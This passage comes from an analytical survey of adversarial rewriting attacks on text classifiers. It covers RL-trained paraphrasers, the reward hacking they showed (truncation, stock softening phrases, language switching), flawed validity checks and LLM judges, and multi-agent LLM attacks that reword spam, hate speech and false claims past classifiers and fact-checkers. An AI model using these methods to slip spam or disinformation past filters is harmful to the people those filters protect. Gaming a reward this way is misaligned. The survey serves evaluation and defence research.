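The last two rows show that the formula rewards a large fall in confidence, whether or not the label changes. With two labels, a rewrite that leaves the classifier 65% sure of the correct label gets the maximum reward, even though the classifier still picks that label. A rewrite that lowers confidence from 0.55 to 0.40 does change the label but gets about half as much.

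These are the five constraints:

| Constraint | Test |
|---|---|
| Same label | An inference model puts the probability that the rewrite contradicts the original below 20% |
| Similar content | The cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors is at least 0.8 |
| Acceptable English | A grammar model gives a probability of at least 50% |
| Similar length | The two sentences differ by at most 30 characters |
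| No added contrast phrase | The rewrite does not start or end with a phrase such as "however" unless the original does |

The first test is much weaker than mutual implication, because a rewrite can add or drop claims and still pass as long as it does not contradict the original.

Before updating the paraphraser, the training subtracts two amounts from the reward:

R = r − b(x) − 0.4 · D

The baseline b(x) is the average reward of 48 rewrites of the same sentence from the most recent check. D measures drift from the original paraphraser. It is the rewrite's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original model, with the difference divided by the number of tokens. Training uses REINFORCE with a baseline. It minimises −R · log π(x′|x), where π(x′|x) is the probability that the paraphraser turns x into x′, so a rewrite becomes more probable when R is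 positive and less probable when R is negative.

Suppose the average reward for a sentence, which serves as the baseline, is 4, and the drift is 1.5, which gives a penalty of 0.6. A rewrite with the maximum reward gets R = 10 − 4 − 0.6 = 5.4. One that breaks a constraint gets 0 − 4 − 0.6 = −4.6. Without the baseline it would get only −0.6, so training would barely discourage it. The drift penalty is meant to keep the text coherent, because the constraints don't rule out every kind of bad sentence.

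### From 15% to 86%

To test the result, Roth and colleagues generated 48 rewrites of each test sentence. They counted a success if at least one fooled the classifier and met all five constraints. They also compared four ways of generating the rewrites. Random sampling picks each word by chance according to its probability, while beam search looks for the most probable sentences overall. Two variants of beam search divide the search into groups and push the groups apart. The "after" columns show the better of two training settings:

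| Method | Rotten Tomatoes, before | After | Financial PhraseBank, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, 6 groups | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, 48 groups | 24.5% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Training turned beam search from the worst method into the best. Before training, the 48 most probable paraphrases of a sentence are near-copies of each other, as in back-translation. Training makes the rewrites that fool the classifier the most probable, so beam search finds them first. An attacker with an untrained paraphraser would not choose beam search, so the fairer baselines are success rates of 30.6% on film reviews and 21.4% on financial news. Training roughly tripled the first and quadrupled the second.

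The exact figures are less certain. Results varied widely between training runs, and each figure comes from whichever of three runs did best on the validation data. The paper's text also gives lower rates for beam search than its table does, 61.9% and 82.0%, without explaining the difference. The paper's comparison with other attacks uses the table's figures.

On the TREC questions, training raised the success rate against BERT from 42.2% to 95.8%, averaged over three runs. But some of these successes are doubtful. One rewrite turned "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?". The first question is about a place and the second could be about directions, so the classifier may have been right to change its label, though the new label, "abbreviation", was wrong for both.

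### Fewer queries, after a great many

Roth and colleagues also ran nine word-substitution attacks under the same five constraints. Here are four of them, with the average number of queries per sentence:

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | Queries | Financial PhraseBank | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE-R (BERT-style replacements) | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
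| IGA (genetic algorithm) | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Replacing, adding and deleting words | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

With about 50 to 75 queries, the best word-substitution attack was 18 points behind the paraphraser on film reviews and 28 points behind on financial news. With 20 to 28 times as many queries as the paraphraser, the strongest word-substitution attack was ahead by 8 points on film reviews and 3 points on financial news. The paraphraser also found many successful rewrites per sentence, averaging 19.6 out of 48 for film reviews and 27.6 out of 48 for financial news.

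The 48 queries don't include those needed for training. After every pass through the data, the researchers generated 48 rewrites of each training and validation sentence to update the baselines and check progress. For the 3,339 film sentences, scoring these rewrites would take about 160,000 queries per pass, and training could run for up to 100 passes. The strongest word-substitution attack could attack about 160 sentences with the queries from a single pass. Someone with a single post to disguise would do better to search for changes to that post. Training makes sense for an attacker with many thousands of texts, or with a private copy of the classifier to practise on. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains offline against cheap models for this reason. It also rewards the fall in confidence, but replaces only a few tokens per text.

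### Tricks the paraphraser learned

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including things the designers never wanted. During training, the paraphraser tried many ways of lowering the classifier's confidence that had little to do with paraphrasing. The examples that Roth and colleagues give all start from the same negative verdict on a film:

| Trick | Result |
|---|---|
| None (original) | safe conduct, however ambitious …, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye |
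| Truncation | safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned |
| Contradiction | safe conduct … hit the entertainment bull's-eye |
| Double negative | … fails to fail to hit the entertainment bull's-eye |
| Contrast phrases | although safe conduct … fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye, nonetheless |
| Change of language | safe conduct, however ambitieux et well-intentioned … |

It also inserted phone numbers, repeated "and" until it reached the maximum length, and reduced the whole review to "safe conduct." Exploiting a reward in ways its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

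The researchers had to adjust the reward repeatedly. They limited length because the paraphraser wrote very short sentences, and they banned contrast phrases because it kept using them to soften its output. They relied on the general constraints to prevent most of the other tricks, but those constraints don't catch everything.

Even the finished paraphraser produced phrases that served the same purpose as the banned ones. For a review that complains of "unlikable characters", it generated a series of rewrites ending in "but there is something". This softens the criticism just as "nonetheless" would, but it isn't on the list of forbidden phrases. In financial news, the paraphraser added positive claims. The sentence "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" counts as negative, but several rewrites said that the company would "also see success in reducing" the jobs, and others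 that it would "benefit". The classifier rated these rewrites positive, and an investor might also read them as good news.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphraser learned phrases that shift the sentiment of many sentences and inserted them widely, when tailored paraphrases would have been better. Part of the rise from 14.5% to 85.5% therefore comes from a few stock phrases. In a small check by three of the researchers, only 59% of the successful financial rewrites kept their label. The stock phrases also suggest that the classifiers can give a mention of "success" more weight than the fact that a company is cutting jobs.

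### Rewarding mutual implication

Kassem and Saad, in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, built the meaning requirement into the reward instead of treating it as a pass-or-fail test. They call their method TPRL, for "targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning". It starts from FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, which they first tuned on about 77,000 pairs of paraphrases. These came from several collections, including the crowd workers' pairs from the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task and the back-translations behind STRAP. The reward is

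r = 0.5 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · MI

where p is the classifier's probability for the correct label and MI is the mutual implication score.

A weighted sum allows a trade between the two halves, which a pass-or-fail test does not. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure of the correct label for the original sentence:

| Rewrite | p | MI | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.95 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Same meaning, classifier less sure | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 |
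| Drops a claim, classifier fooled | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Unrelated sentence, classifier fooled | 0.05 | 0 | 0.475 |

Dropping a claim removes the entailment in one direction, so MI falls to about 0.5. In this example, the greater effect on the classifier outweighs that loss. Kassem and Saad later discard rewrites with an MI below 0.5, which would exclude the unrelated sentence but might keep the one with the missing claim.

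They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to REINFORCE that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. Like Roth and colleagues, they penalised drift from the original paraphraser.

The table shows how often five classifiers were right about the rewrites, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. DeBERTa is another relative of BERT.

| Classifier | FLAN-T5 before TPRL | After TPRL | StyleAdv |
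|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 64.4% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| BERT, large | 64.9% | 41.5% | 30.0% |
| RoBERTa, base | 67.5% | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.8% | 40.3% | 28.0% |
| DeBERTa, large | 63.4% | 34.7% | 36.8% |

Training made the paraphraser much more effective against all five, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the untrained paraphraser's results were missing for some datasets. StyleAdv was still more effective against four of them, but it had the advantage of 50 tries at each sentence.

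TPRL's rewrites were clearly closer to the originals than StyleAdv's on only one of two measures. Against BERT-base, they scored 90 out of 100 on mutual implication, and StyleAdv's scored 58, but TPRL's reward includes that score, so a high one is expected. On an ordinary sentence-similarity measure, which the reward leaves out, the two were almost level, at 74 and 75.

One of the paper's sample rewrites changes the meaning of the original review. A reviewer who is tired of films that repeat the same ideas says that *The Bourne Identity* proves "a fresh take is always possible". In TPRL's version, the film proves that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is close to the opposite. Both sentences praise the film, so the original label is still correct.

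TPRL's paraphraser never learned an effective attack against BERT-base on hate speech, and its rewards stayed low. SCPN and StyleAdv also did worst on hate speech, so whatever makes these classifiers hard to fool may affect trained paraphrasers as well.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) applies the same approach to a larger model, training the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to make sentences hard for a translation system while keeping their meaning. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, compares several rewrites of the same sentence and makes those with higher rewards than the rest more probable. The group thus replaces the stored baseline used by Roth and colleagues.

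### Does a trained attack work on other classifiers?

A paraphraser is a greater threat if it also fools classifiers it was not trained against. The attacker could then train it entirely against a private model and send the real target only a few queries.

Kassem and Saad describe what TPRL learned as "universal". They added rewrites aimed at one classifier to another classifier's training data, and the second classifier's accuracy usually improved. On SST-2, the large BERT rose from 91.4% to 93.2% with rewrites aimed at the smaller RoBERTa, but only to 92.6% with rewrites aimed at itself. These results show that the rewrites are useful training data for other classifiers, but not that the rewrites would have fooled those classifiers. Testing that would have required running the second classifier on the rewrites before retraining it.

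More direct evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, which are also classifiers. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphraser against several detectors at once and found that its rewrites also evaded detectors not used in training.

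## How many successful rewrites keep their meaning?

To find out how many successful rewrites still have their original label, researchers ask people to read a sample. The answers range from 3% to 100%:

| Researchers | Texts | Attack | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues | Film reviews (SST) | SCPN | 77.1% |
| | | Back-translation | 68.1% |
| | Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 77.7% |
| | | Back-translation | 81.0% |
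| Qi and colleagues | Film reviews (SST-2) | StyleAdv | 49.5% |
| | | SCPN | 43% |
| | | GAN | 3% |
| Roth and colleagues | Financial news | Untrained paraphraser | 100% |
| | | Trained paraphraser | 59% |
| | | Strongest word-substitution attack | 50% |

Iyyer and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 100 successful rewrites per attack, for example as positive or negative, and compared their choices with the original label. Qi and colleagues instead sampled 200 rewrites per attack, asked three annotators whether each had the same sentiment as the original, and took the majority answer.

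The difference matters most for garbled sentences. A worker who has to call a meaningless sentence positive or negative will match the original label about half the time by chance. An annotator who has to say whether it has the same sentiment as the original can answer "no". That is probably why the GAN attack had only six valid rewrites out of 200. Its sentences had an average perplexity of over 4,600 against BERT, so many of them can't have made much sense, and the attack probably didn't cleanly reverse the sentiment of the other 194.

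In Roth and colleagues' study, three of the researchers judged rewrites of 41 financial sentences without knowing which attack had produced each one. They decided whether an investor would expect the same effect on the share price from the rewrite as from the original. The trained paraphraser often produced dozens of successful rewrites of one sentence, so a clustering program picked roughly six to twelve varied ones for them to read.

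The untrained paraphraser's perfect score comes from an easier test than the trained paraphraser's 59%. Readers judged the trained paraphraser on all 41 sentences, but the untrained one only on the 18 where it had fooled the classifier. All three attacks had succeeded on these 18, so the classifier may get them wrong after almost any rewording.

### What would unaltered text score?

People disagree about the sentiment of ordinary reviews too, so even a perfect paraphraser might not reach 100%. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), a different team from the makers of the RewritingSampler, asked crowd workers about 50 unaltered reviews. The workers' answers matched the recorded sentiment 86% of the time and contradicted it 6% of the time. In most other cases, the workers couldn't tell.

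The same survey covered short restaurant and business reviews altered by word-substitution attacks. With TextFooler at its stronger setting, 69% of answers matched the original sentiment. Of the 31% that did not, 14 percentage points would probably have been mismatches even without the attack, and the attack accounts for the other 17. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses the same comparison to define validity, treating a set of adversarial examples as partly invalid if people label them less accurately than the originals. Iyyer and colleagues give no such baseline for their film reviews, so some of the 22.9% of SCPN rewrites that failed may have come from reviews that were already ambiguous.

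For some tasks, readers can't judge the label at all. In the lie-detector experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, whether a statement is a lie depends on what happened to the person who made it, so they asked participants how realistically each statement followed from a summary of the original story. They discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites on this basis, almost a quarter, but none of the language model's, so people trying to fool a classifier evidently can't be relied on to keep to the story either.

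### Multiplying success by validity

An attack's success rate times its validity estimates how often it finds a real adversarial example. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a corrected figure of this kind as the "real" attack success rate, counting only rewrites that readers would take to mean the same as the original. For the attacks on BERT with SST-2, where the standard is the weaker one of keeping the sentiment, the calculation gives:

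| Attack | Success rate | Validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 91.47% | 49.5% | about 45% |
| SCPN | 52.84% | 43% | about 23% |
| GAN | 26.42% | 3% | under 1% |

Qi and colleagues attacked three classifiers and don't say which of them the 200 sampled rewrites had fooled, so these products assume that rewrites that fooled BERT were valid about as often as those in the sample. They also assume that the majority vote is correct. With sampling error alone, StyleAdv's product could be anywhere from about 39% to 52%, and SCPN's from about 19% to 26%. StyleAdv is still well ahead, but mostly because it fools the classifier more often. The difference in validity, 99 valid rewrites against 86, could easily be due to chance.

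The product also works only if each input contributes one rewrite. StyleAdv meets this condition, because it keeps only the successful rewrite closest to the original. For attacks that return many rewrites, the success rate counts inputs while validity counts rewrites, and multiplying the two can go wrong in either direction. Here are two invented cases, each with ten reviews and 100 successful rewrites:

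| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rewrites | 10 of every review | 91 of one review, 1 of each of the others |
| Valid rewrites | 5 of every review | All 91, and none of the rest |
| Validity | 50% | 91% |
| Success rate × validity | 50% | 91% |
| Reviews with a valid rewrite | 100% | 10% |

This matters for attacks like Roth and colleagues' paraphraser. The readers saw rewrites from a version that uses beam search with six groups, which succeeded on about 80% of the financial test sentences. If 59% of those successes are valid, the success rate falls to 47%. But a person could read through the successful rewrites and pick out a valid one wherever there was one, so as many as 80% of the sentences could be open to attack. Even 47% is more than three times the 13% that the untrained paraphraser achieved with the same search, all of it valid as far as the readers could tell. Training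 therefore seems to have produced a real gain as well as many bad paraphrases, if the 41 sentences are typical. They may not be, since Roth and colleagues chose sentences on which both the trained paraphraser and the word-substitution attack had succeeded.

### A better classifier can make an attack look worse

The share of successful rewrites that are valid depends on the classifier as well as the paraphraser. People judge only the rewrites that changed the classifier's output. Some of these keep their true label, and the classifier gets them wrong. Others have a new true label, and the classifier correctly changes its output to match. A more accurate classifier reduces the number of the first kind but not the second, so a smaller share of the successful rewrites are valid.

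Suppose, purely for illustration, that a paraphraser produces 1,000 rewrites and 10% of them change the true label. Two classifiers both follow the change 90% of the time. On the rewrites that keep their label, one classifier errs 30% of the time and the other 5%:

| | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label kept, classifier wrong | 270 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Label changed, classifier follows | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
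| Apparent successes | 360 | 135 |
| Validity | 270/360 = 75% | 45/135 = 33% |
| Success rate × validity | 27% | 4.5% |

The paraphraser is the same in both columns, yet its validity falls from 75% to 33%. In general, if a share c of rewrites change the true label, the classifier follows a share f of those changes, and it errs on a share e of the other rewrites, then

validity = (1 − c)e / ((1 − c)e + cf)

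which falls as e falls. The last row of the table does not have this problem. It equals (1 − c)e, the share of all rewrites that are real adversarial examples, so it falls only because the classifier has improved.

Repeated tries make the effect much stronger. Suppose 10% of rewrites change the true label, and a classifier changes its output on 90% of those and never on the others. Each rewrite then has a 9% chance of changing the output. An attacker who tries up to 50 independent rewrites, stopping at the first change, will "succeed" with probability 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or about 99%, and every success will be invalid. Real rewrites aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a high success rate when the attacker gets many tries is weak evidence of a bad classifier unless someone has read the rewrites.

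This selection effect may help explain why people found 77.1% of SCPN's successful rewrites of film reviews valid in one experiment and 43% in another. Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 83.1% accuracy, using ten templates. Qi and colleagues later attacked classifiers with 88% to 92% accuracy and allowed up to 50 queries. Both differences would lower validity in the second experiment. However, neither paper tests this explanation, and the readers in the two experiments answered different questions. A direct test would have the same people judge the SCPN rewrites that succeeded against each kind of classifier.

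### Do automatic checks agree with readers?

Reading every rewrite is slow, so most attacks rely on automatic checks to discard bad ones. Morris and colleagues tested how well such checks worked for two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and an older one based on a genetic algorithm. Both limited how far the vectors of the original and altered text could differ. They took 100 successful rewrites for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten crowd workers per rewrite whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

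They worded the question carefully because many earlier studies had asked how "similar" two texts were. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning, so answers to that question overstate how well word-substitution attacks preserve meaning.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's limits until readers did agree, on average, that the meaning was the same. This required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement (TextFooler had used 0.5) and at least 0.98 between the two sentences. They also added a grammar checker. The attack on BERT all but collapsed:

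| Dataset | Meaning score, before | After | Success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's success evidently depended on changes that the average reader would not accept. But the share of original successes that were valid could differ from a tenth, because strict limits also reject some good examples and an average of 4 still allows many bad ones.

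Paraphrase attacks can't simply copy these limits. Removing only the word-by-word check, which compares each word with its replacement, raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the sentence-level check raised it to 28.7%. The word-by-word check therefore mattered more, but a rewritten sentence often has no such pairs of words to compare.

The sentence-level limit doesn't carry over either. A word-substitution attack leaves most of a sentence alone, so the vectors for the original and altered sentences stay close together even if the meaning changes. Bethany and colleagues, who rewrite whole claims to fool fact-checking systems, also set their limit from human ratings, using 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and arrived at 0.61. They used a different model to compute the vectors, which also affects the number, but a limit of 0.98 would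 presumably have ruled out nearly all their rewrites, good and bad.

Similarity between sentence vectors gives some indication of whether a rewrite keeps its meaning. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, it matched readers' judgments of paraphrase quality better than word overlap did. One of the attacks, HotFlip, uses the classifier's internals to choose its replacements. At the stronger setting, its altered reviews scored 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, compared with 88.5 for TextFooler. The gap in vector similarity was much larger, with HotFlip at 38 and TextFooler at 84. Readers called 81% of HotFlip's examples bad paraphrases and 74% of TextFooler's examples good ones.

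Measures of fluency are more reliable, but they do not measure meaning. Xu and colleagues found that a score based on the probability a language model gives a sentence, closely related to perplexity, agreed well with how natural readers found the text. At the stronger setting, readers found TextFooler's reviews slightly more natural than the unaltered ones (74% against 72%), although fewer of them kept their sentiment. A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English did much worse than the probability-based score and scored strings of jumbled words as very acceptable.

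### When the attack finds the checker's mistakes

A validity check can match readers' judgments on ordinary text and still fail when an attack searches for rewrites that pass it. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a rewrite second-order if it fools the model that checks validity rather than the classifier. The results count such a rewrite as a classifier error, even though the checker made the mistake.

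Morris measured this danger by attacking the similarity models directly. Second-order examples existed but were usually less common than real ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares vectors for whole sentences, worked well as a limit on attacks, while BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors, was almost useless. Moraffah and Liu's attack, S2B2, uses BERTScore to guide its search, but they sensibly report similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

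The financial rewrites that Roth and colleagues judged are the clearest example of automatic constraints failing when a paraphraser is trained against them. Every rewrite had passed the constraints. Readers accepted all the rewrites from the untrained paraphraser but rejected 41% of those from the trained one, which had been trained to write text that passed the constraints and lowered the classifier's confidence. The sample is small and the untrained paraphraser had easier sentences, but the difference is what one would expect if training had exploited gaps in the constraints. One such gap allowed a rewrite to add good news to a report of job cuts. Requiring the original and the rewrite to imply each other would close this gap, but it would also reject more of the acceptable rewrites.

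Optimising a rewrite doesn't always distort its meaning. Kaneko had three annotators with a research background compare paraphrased abstracts of scientific papers. Paraphrases chosen to raise a language model's review score kept their meaning about as well as plain paraphrases, with no significant difference. Those from a rival attack with no explicit requirement to preserve meaning did significantly worse than both. An abstract gives an attacker many phrases to reword. Raising a score may also require less drastic changes than reversing a verdict on one sentence.

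Automatic scores can also overstate how well long texts keep their meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to attack systems that assess the credibility of text. Its examples had automatic meaning scores between 0.68 and 0.86, but the manual check found that only 11% preserved the meaning. The team checked a subset themselves and put the figure at about 15%. They attribute much of the gap to examples in which one sentence out of several changes its meaning, which lowers the automatic score a little but leads a person to reject the whole example.

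### Language models as judges

Recent attacks often ask a large language model whether a rewrite means the same as the original. Researchers usually test such a judge with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the share of items on which they agree and q is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both accept half of all rewrites, q is 0.5, and agreement on 82% of them gives a kappa of 0.64.

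*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with two human annotators in judging whether two texts mean the same, using 150 examples from several attacks. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The model therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a better result than any reported for the older checks.

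People disagree about whether a rewrite keeps its meaning. Bethany and colleagues had three annotators rate 200 pairs of claims. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was a perfect 1.0 on whether the text was coherent but 0.610 on whether the meaning was the same. In the study by Morris and colleagues, on average only about five workers in ten chose the most common answer on the five-point scale. No automatic judge can be much more accurate than the human answers used to test it, and other readers would have accepted some of the rewrites that any study counts as invalid.

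High agreement can also be uninformative. For *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o rated 2,400 paraphrases on a five-point scale and found only five failures. Its score exactly matched the rounded average of three human ratings 83.3% of the time. But when almost every paraphrase is good, a judge that approves everything will look nearly as reliable as a careful one, and *Brittlebench* warns that agreement statistics become unstable in such cases. These were also general test paraphrases, whereas the successful output of an attack contains far more bad rewrites, which a judge has to be able to spot.

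Another approach is to have the language model label the altered text, as a human annotator would. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o this way to help distinguish the target classifier's real errors from changes in meaning, and also reports human labels. The human labels are needed because GPT-4o is then acting as a classifier, and a rewrite that misleads BERT might mislead it too. A valid adversarial example would then be counted as a change of meaning. Bethany and colleagues avoid this by asking GPT-4o only whether the core claim has stayed the same. They also require each rewrite to pass the vector and BERTScore limits, so a fault in any one check is less likely to let through a rewrite that changes the meaning.

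### One attack, two success rates

Qi and colleagues report a 32.98% success rate for SCPN against BERT on AG's News, while Moraffah and Liu report 63.4% with the same size of BERT. The number of tries can't easily explain the gap. Qi and colleagues let SCPN query the classifier up to 50 times per text, whereas Moraffah and Liu classed it as a "blind" attack that gets no feedback, which ought to lower its success rate.

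Other differences could have affected the results. Moraffah and Liu used a ready-made copy of SCPN from a public collection of attacks, and each group fine-tuned its own BERT. The two groups may also have filtered the paraphrases differently, and an attack that keeps more rewrites with missing content would fool a news classifier more often. Qi and colleagues had people check only film reviews, and Moraffah and Liu had no human check, so the number of valid news rewrites in either experiment is unknown.

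Validity figures are no easier to compare. Roth and colleagues point out that they vary with the instructions, the strictness of the readers and the dataset, and that there is no standard procedure. They think it matters most to treat all the attacks in one study alike. By that standard, we can reasonably say that StyleAdv beat SCPN in Qi and colleagues' experiment. But SCPN's 77.1% and the trained paraphraser's 59% come from different studies, so they don't show that SCPN's paraphrases are better.

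Morris and colleagues showed that comparing success rates across papers can be misleading. TextFooler's published rates were higher than those of the older genetic attack because it allowed much looser synonyms and so accepted worse examples, not because it had a better way of searching for replacements. When they ran both searches on film reviews under TextFooler's own limits, the genetic attack succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic attack's slightly higher success rates took more than 40 times as many queries.

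## Do classifiers built on large language models withstand rewording?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their categories from labelled examples, so they could come to rely on wording particular to one dataset. A large language model can classify text without that training. The user gives it the text and an instruction, called a prompt, such as "Is this message spam?", and the model outputs a label. It was trained on far more varied writing than a set of film reviews, so unfamiliar phrasing ought to cause fewer errors.

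Ordinary rewording seems to matter little on average, but it can change individual answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asks models whether to protect a living being or an object first, found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Rewording left their accuracy about the same but changed 8–23% of their answers, so it must have introduced about as many errors as it corrected. An attacker would only need to find the rewordings that introduce errors.

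Language models also make the attacker's job easier. The attacker can describe the rewrite they want instead of training a paraphraser. If the rewrite fails, they can change the description or have a second language model change it.

### Working out why a message looks like spam

The attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* target GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024. Each had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, the last in the form of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated blatantly false. The more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives several jobs to copies of one language model:

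1. One copy explains why the text got its label. For a spam message, it might point to the phrase "free offer".
2. A second copy turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. A third copy writes the new text.
4. A fourth copy scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The rewrite needs at least a 7 from GPT-4o or a 6 from Llama.
5. If the target still gives the right label, or the score is too low, the first two copies revise their work. The attack stops after eight rounds of feedback.

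A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, leaves out the first two steps. Its rewriting model gets the same general instructions every time, and its only feedback is whether its last attempt worked. With GPT-4o, it cost 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for the dynamic version.

In the main experiment, each target model also did all the attacker's jobs, so GPT-4o attacked GPT-4o. These are the success rates on texts that the target had labelled correctly:

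| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (text messages) | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam (second dataset) | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An older method, PromptAttack, also has a language model make the changes, but its fixed instructions ask for typos, synonyms or a paraphrase regardless of why the text got its label. It never succeeded on more than 1.2% of texts. Guidance greatly increases the success rate, but it may do so by pushing the rewriting model to remove the content the label was based on.

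### Is the rewrite still hateful?

In one example, a tweet that rated someone out of ten used a sexist insult, which the rewrite replaced with "this person". The new tweet is rude but hardly hate speech, so a classifier that changes its label is probably right. *From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges such "neutralizing effects", which make the 96.8% very weak evidence of how well GPT-4o detects hate speech. Some of the fake news changed similarly. A false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the failed solar company Solyndra became a claim that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and could have a different rating.

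Spam can be rewritten much more heavily and still be spam, because the label depends on the message's purpose. One alert urged the recipient to call a number about a customer service announcement. The rewrite was a polite note about changes to a monthly subscription, with the same number to call. The meaning changed, but the message was still spam. The spam figures are therefore the most believable in the table. However, many rewrites had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, and the classifier might then recognise the message.

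Nobody measured how many of the rewrites human readers would accept, and the automatic scores differ widely. Llama rated its own hate-speech rewrites 7.7 out of 10 on average for similarity to the originals, while the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors averaged only 0.10. The paper attributes this gap to the vectors, which can indeed score opposite statements as similar, but that doesn't show that Llama gave lower scores to rewrites that had lost their insults. Llama also gave high scores to spam rewrites that contained only fragments of the original, which probably explains why the static attack did so well on spam.

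When GPT-4o handled the attacker's tasks and Llama was only the target, the dynamic attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60.9% on fake news and from 86% to 53% on toxic comments. The paper concludes that success depends mostly on how well the attacker's model writes. But GPT-4o also judged similarity in this experiment, and it may have rejected rewrites that Llama would have passed, which would also lower the success rate.

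The successful rewrites were then tested on other classifiers that had played no part in the attack. Those that had fooled GPT-4o also fooled a hate-speech classifier every time, and fooled spam classifiers 86.3% of the time on one spam set and 99.3% on the other. Such transfer would normally suggest that the classifiers share a weakness. But the hate-speech result would be the same if the rewrites were no longer hateful and every classifier had labelled them correctly. That explanation is less plausible for spam.

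### Ten tries against a fact-checker

Bethany and colleagues checked more carefully that rewrites preserved the original meaning, and they attacked complete fact-checking systems. These systems search for evidence about a claim, then classify whether the evidence supports it. Rewording the claim can make the search miss relevant evidence or cause an error in that classification.

They tested four systems on 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Verifact combines Google searches with GPT-4o-mini. ICL also uses Google, but with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by a few worked examples. Sonar, from the company Perplexity, is a model with live web search. ClaimBuster is older and looks for evidence by matching words. About 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false, so a program that always answered "false" would do about as well as Sonar, the most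 accurate of the four.

The attacker sees only the classifier's verdict, "true" or "false". One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second GPT-4o agent reviews the earlier attempts and their scores for meaning and fluency, then writes new instructions for the first. This continues for up to ten queries. A rewrite counts as a success only if the classifier gives it the wrong verdict, it passes two similarity limits, GPT-4o judges that it keeps the core claim, and GPT-4o-mini judges that it reads coherently.

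| System | Accuracy before attack | Best word- or character-level attack | Rewriting agent alone | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

The last three columns are success rates. Most of the attack's success comes from the first agent, which gets ten tries even without new instructions. The second agent adds 10 points against ICL, about 5 against the other two modern systems and 2 against ClaimBuster, where there was little left to gain.

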